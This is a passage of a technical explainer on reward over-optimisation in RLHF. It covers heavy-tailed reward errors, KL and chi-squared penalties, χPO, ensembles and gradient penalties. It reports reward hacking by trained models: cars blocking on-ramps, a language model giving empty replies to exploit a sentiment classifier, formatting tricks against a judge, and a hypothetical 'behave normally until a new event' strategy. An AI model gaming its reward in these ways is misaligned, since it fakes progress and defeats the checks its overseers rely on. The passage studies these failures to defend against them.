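If the error is independent of the gold reward, the second factor has the same average at every level of gold reward, so it cancels when we rescale. The gold rewards under the target then have the same distribution as they would with a perfect proxy at the same $\beta$. But the model also shifts toward outputs with high errors, which adds KL divergence without raising the gold reward. In the earlier example, where gold reward and error were normal with equal variances, this shift accounts for half of the KL divergence.

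### Rare but enormous errors

The cancellation requires $\exp(e/\beta)$ to have a finite average. If the error $e$ is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, that average is infinite for every $\beta$. The penalised objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$. The reference model then produces errors above one million with probability $10^{-12}$. Now raise the total probability of those outputs to $10^{-4}$ and scale all the others down slightly. The mean proxy reward rises by at least $10^{-4}\times10^{6} = 100$, while the KL divergence is only

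$$10^{-4}\log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}} + (1-10^{-4})\log(1-10^{-4}) \approx 0.0017 \text{ nats}.$$

Larger errors raise the mean proxy reward even more per nat of KL divergence. Giving a probability of $10^{-8}$ to errors above $10^{12}$ adds at least 10,000 to the mean proxy reward and about 0.0000004 nats to the KL divergence. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, giving a probability of $10^{-4}$ to errors above one million would add about 50 million nats.

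Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, there are models with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small divergence. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the proxy reward becomes very high while the gold reward ends up no better than before training. In the example, 9,999 answers in 10,000 still come from the original distribution, so the outcome is less severe than the name suggests unless the remaining answer does serious harm.

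The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would grow together, which could allow real improvement. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed value, because the easiest way to keep raising the proxy reward may then be to produce more extreme errors.

Selecting outputs by proxy reward, instead of training with a KL penalty, has the same weakness. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, and when the error has a much heavier tail, a very high proxy reward is almost always due to a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, the average gold reward of outputs accepted above a proxy threshold eventually returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

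### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chatbot's text. Starling's rewards on random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the tests were ambiguous.

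Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. The chatbot's probability of producing it was about $e^{-1340}$. Raising that probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase the mean reward by only 0.019. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a tiny divergence gave an enormous reward.

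These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested, though no search can cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its reward distribution cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but it could still behave as if it were over the range that matters.

If tails are light, the favourable theorem seems to rule out the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the assumption of independence must fail, and they give an example of how little it takes. Let the gold reward be standard normal. Outputs with a gold reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the very highest proxy rewards belong to these middling outputs. Stricter selection therefore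 pushes the average gold reward toward 1 instead of raising it without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but middling outputs with a gold reward near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.)

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that the errors of real reward models depend on the kind of output. They learned which tokens could follow each other in the proxy reward model's training data, and called a response supported if it contained only such tokens. They paired responses from throughout a training run with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and a gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.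 Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so the model was moving toward outputs on which the proxy was less reliable.

A model can also exploit a reward with little KL divergence from the reference model, even without extreme scores. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without an answer key, where the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The model can get this reward by changing its final answer without changing its reasoning. If the reference model would give a certain answer 10% of the time after any line of reasoning, always giving that answer adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence, however long the reasoning is. Over a 1,000-token response, that averages only 0.0023 nats per token.

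### Penalties that respond more strongly to rare outputs

Because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio $p/p_0$, it responds weakly when a very rare output becomes much more common. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} - 1\right).$$

In the heavy-tailed example, outputs with errors above one million became $10^8$ times as likely, reaching a probability of $10^{-4}$. They add only 0.0018 nats to the KL divergence, which multiplies their new probability by the logarithm of that ratio, about 18. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 10,000.

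Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that limiting this divergence protects the gold reward without assuming independent errors or light tails. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, and let $\rho > 0$ be their correlation there. We can then write

$$\tilde s = \rho\,\tilde g + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z,$$

where $z$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model. Under the trained model, the mean of $z$ is $\sum_x p_0(x)\,\big(p(x)/p_0(x)-1\big)\,z(x)$, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives their bound:

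$$\mathbb{E}_p[\tilde g] \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[\tilde s] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_0)}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.7 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the bound guarantees some improvement once the proxy reward has risen by more than 0.71 standard deviations. A less accurate proxy needs a stronger penalty. The bound requires a finite variance, so it would cover an error tail of $t^{-3}$ but not one of $t^{-2}$. A $t^{-3}$ tail still allows catastrophic Goodhart under KL.

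Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the gold reward was short commuting times and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let cars already on the motorway go faster while the rest waited indefinitely. The reference behaviour came from human drivers, who almost never do this.

The experiments also compared penalising changes in the choice of action with penalising changes in how often the system visits each situation and acts there. These are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response, but a small change in each of many actions can lead a system somewhere very different. The table shows the median gold reward over five runs, with higher numbers better:

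| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

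The KL penalty on visits prevented most of the damage in every setting. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over it was 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared penalty's advantage was much clearer in the tomato-watering grid. In pandemic control, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visits to situations, regardless of the actions taken there. Each figure uses whichever of the tested penalty strengths gave the best gold reward, which a developer normally could not see.

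### A penalty that is harder to set badly

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to learning from a fixed set of preferences. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log ratio $\log(p/p_0)$ with $p/p_0 + \log(p/p_0)$, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal model can make no output more than about 9 times as likely as it is under the reference model. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000 times.

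With a suitable $\beta$, χPO provably does nearly as well as any model whose outputs the preference data cover well. The amount of data it needs grows with the chi-squared divergence between that model and the reference. For ordinary DPO, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce, because training may result in that model by mistake.

An example from the paper shows how such a mistake happens. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare answers about once in 2,000 attempts, and one of these is worth 1 and the other nothing. All other answers are worth nothing. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 comparisons contains neither rare answer, so the reward model can't learn from the data which of them is good. Suppose it scores them the wrong way round. With a KL penalty, the decent answer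 then gets at least 90% of the probability only if $\beta$ is between about 0.11 and 0.22. With the mixed penalty, any $\beta$ from about 0.0025 to 0.13 works.

The experiments with real summaries fit this pattern. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its output with a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs:

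| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, a penalty strength of 0.05 and one training pass, the two methods are indistinguishable. They differ widely when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long, partly because the same $\beta$ is a stronger restraint in χPO. The main benefit of χPO is therefore a wider range of safe settings, which matters because the developer usually can't measure the gold reward to tune $\beta$.

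The limit on probability ratios that widens the safety margin also applies to good outputs. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the mixed penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would keep the success rate below 1%, even with a perfect reward. A KL penalty of the same strength would allow about 96%. Chi-squared penalties therefore suit cases where the reference model is already competent and the reward is doubtful.

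### Faults in the reference model

A penalty toward the reference model also preserves that model's faults, unless the reward discourages them strongly enough. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a harmful error, and the proxy scores these answers 0.1 lower than the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target still makes the error 0.37% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once penalised training is near its optimum, making bad outputs rarer must lower the average return, including the penalty.

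A more serious problem is that the reference model only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a trained model can stay close to the imitator while moving far from the people being imitated. If people never take a certain action but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a trained model that matches the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

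A cautious imitator cannot rule out that people would suddenly behave differently in a situation unlike anything in its training data. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One such pattern is to act normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximises reward. Data from before the event cannot be evidence against this pattern.

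If the imitator gives a pattern a weight of $q$, switching to it adds at most $\log(1/q)$ nats to the total KL divergence, however long the new behaviour lasts. The KL penalty for following a simple pattern can therefore be small even if no person would ever follow it. More training data reduces this problem only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. They trained one copy as a teacher and used another as the student. The reward was a separate classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They found a constant KL penalty hard to tune, because it either became negligible once the teacher found a high-reward strategy or prevented learning. They instead gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

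With a limit of 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, because once a conversation consists of silence, the original model also assigns a high probability to more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher also shifted toward empty replies but could not make every reply empty. Comparisons using GPT-3.5 favoured the original model's conversations over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

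A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to adopt any behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations stay silent even that often, so the model probably moved further from human behaviour than from its reference. With the same total budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. They therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment supports the part of the theory about simple patterns that require little divergence, but it doesn't show that the best strategies for earning reward are usually simple.

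One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. If the true model is among these, the system's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people themselves, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

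### Reducing the proxy's errors

An ensemble of reward models reduces the proxy's error directly, without limiting the distance from the reference model. Dai and colleagues describe two versions that Coste and others proposed in 2023. One uses the lowest score that any member of the ensemble gives, and the other lowers the score when the members disagree. Both reduce the reward for a response that only one member overrates.

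An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with normal distributions, half of an unusually high proxy reward was real quality. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise that share to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models raise it to only 63%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%. Dai and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members could make similar errors on unfamiliar responses.

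Ensembles would not solve the heavy-tailed problem either. If five independent errors each exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, the smallest of them exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-10}$, which is still a heavy tail. Giving a probability of $10^{-4}$ to outputs where all five errors exceed one million would add only 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but a cap can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a large one if both were beyond the cap.

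Dai and colleagues instead steer training away from responses that the reward model cannot score reliably. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the preference data do not support, and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. The model can then move far from its reference as long as it keeps to supported tokens, whereas a KL penalty restrains any movement away from the reference. They report less over-optimisation than with the methods they compared it against. The restriction would also exclude good answers of kinds missing from the preference data.

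Ackermann and colleagues argue that a sharply changing reward can signal an exploit, because exploits often depend on precise details, such as unusual formatting that leads a judge to score wrongly. Their method penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, which favours solutions where small changes to the model have little effect. In one experiment, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a larger language model as the judge. When the model began to exploit the judge, the gradient grew suddenly and the true reward collapsed. This did not happen with the gradient penalty.

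They report that the method outperformed a KL penalty when rewards came from learned reward models, answer checkers and language-model judges. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous outputs with bell-shaped variation, which text does not have. It also does not cover exploits where the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.
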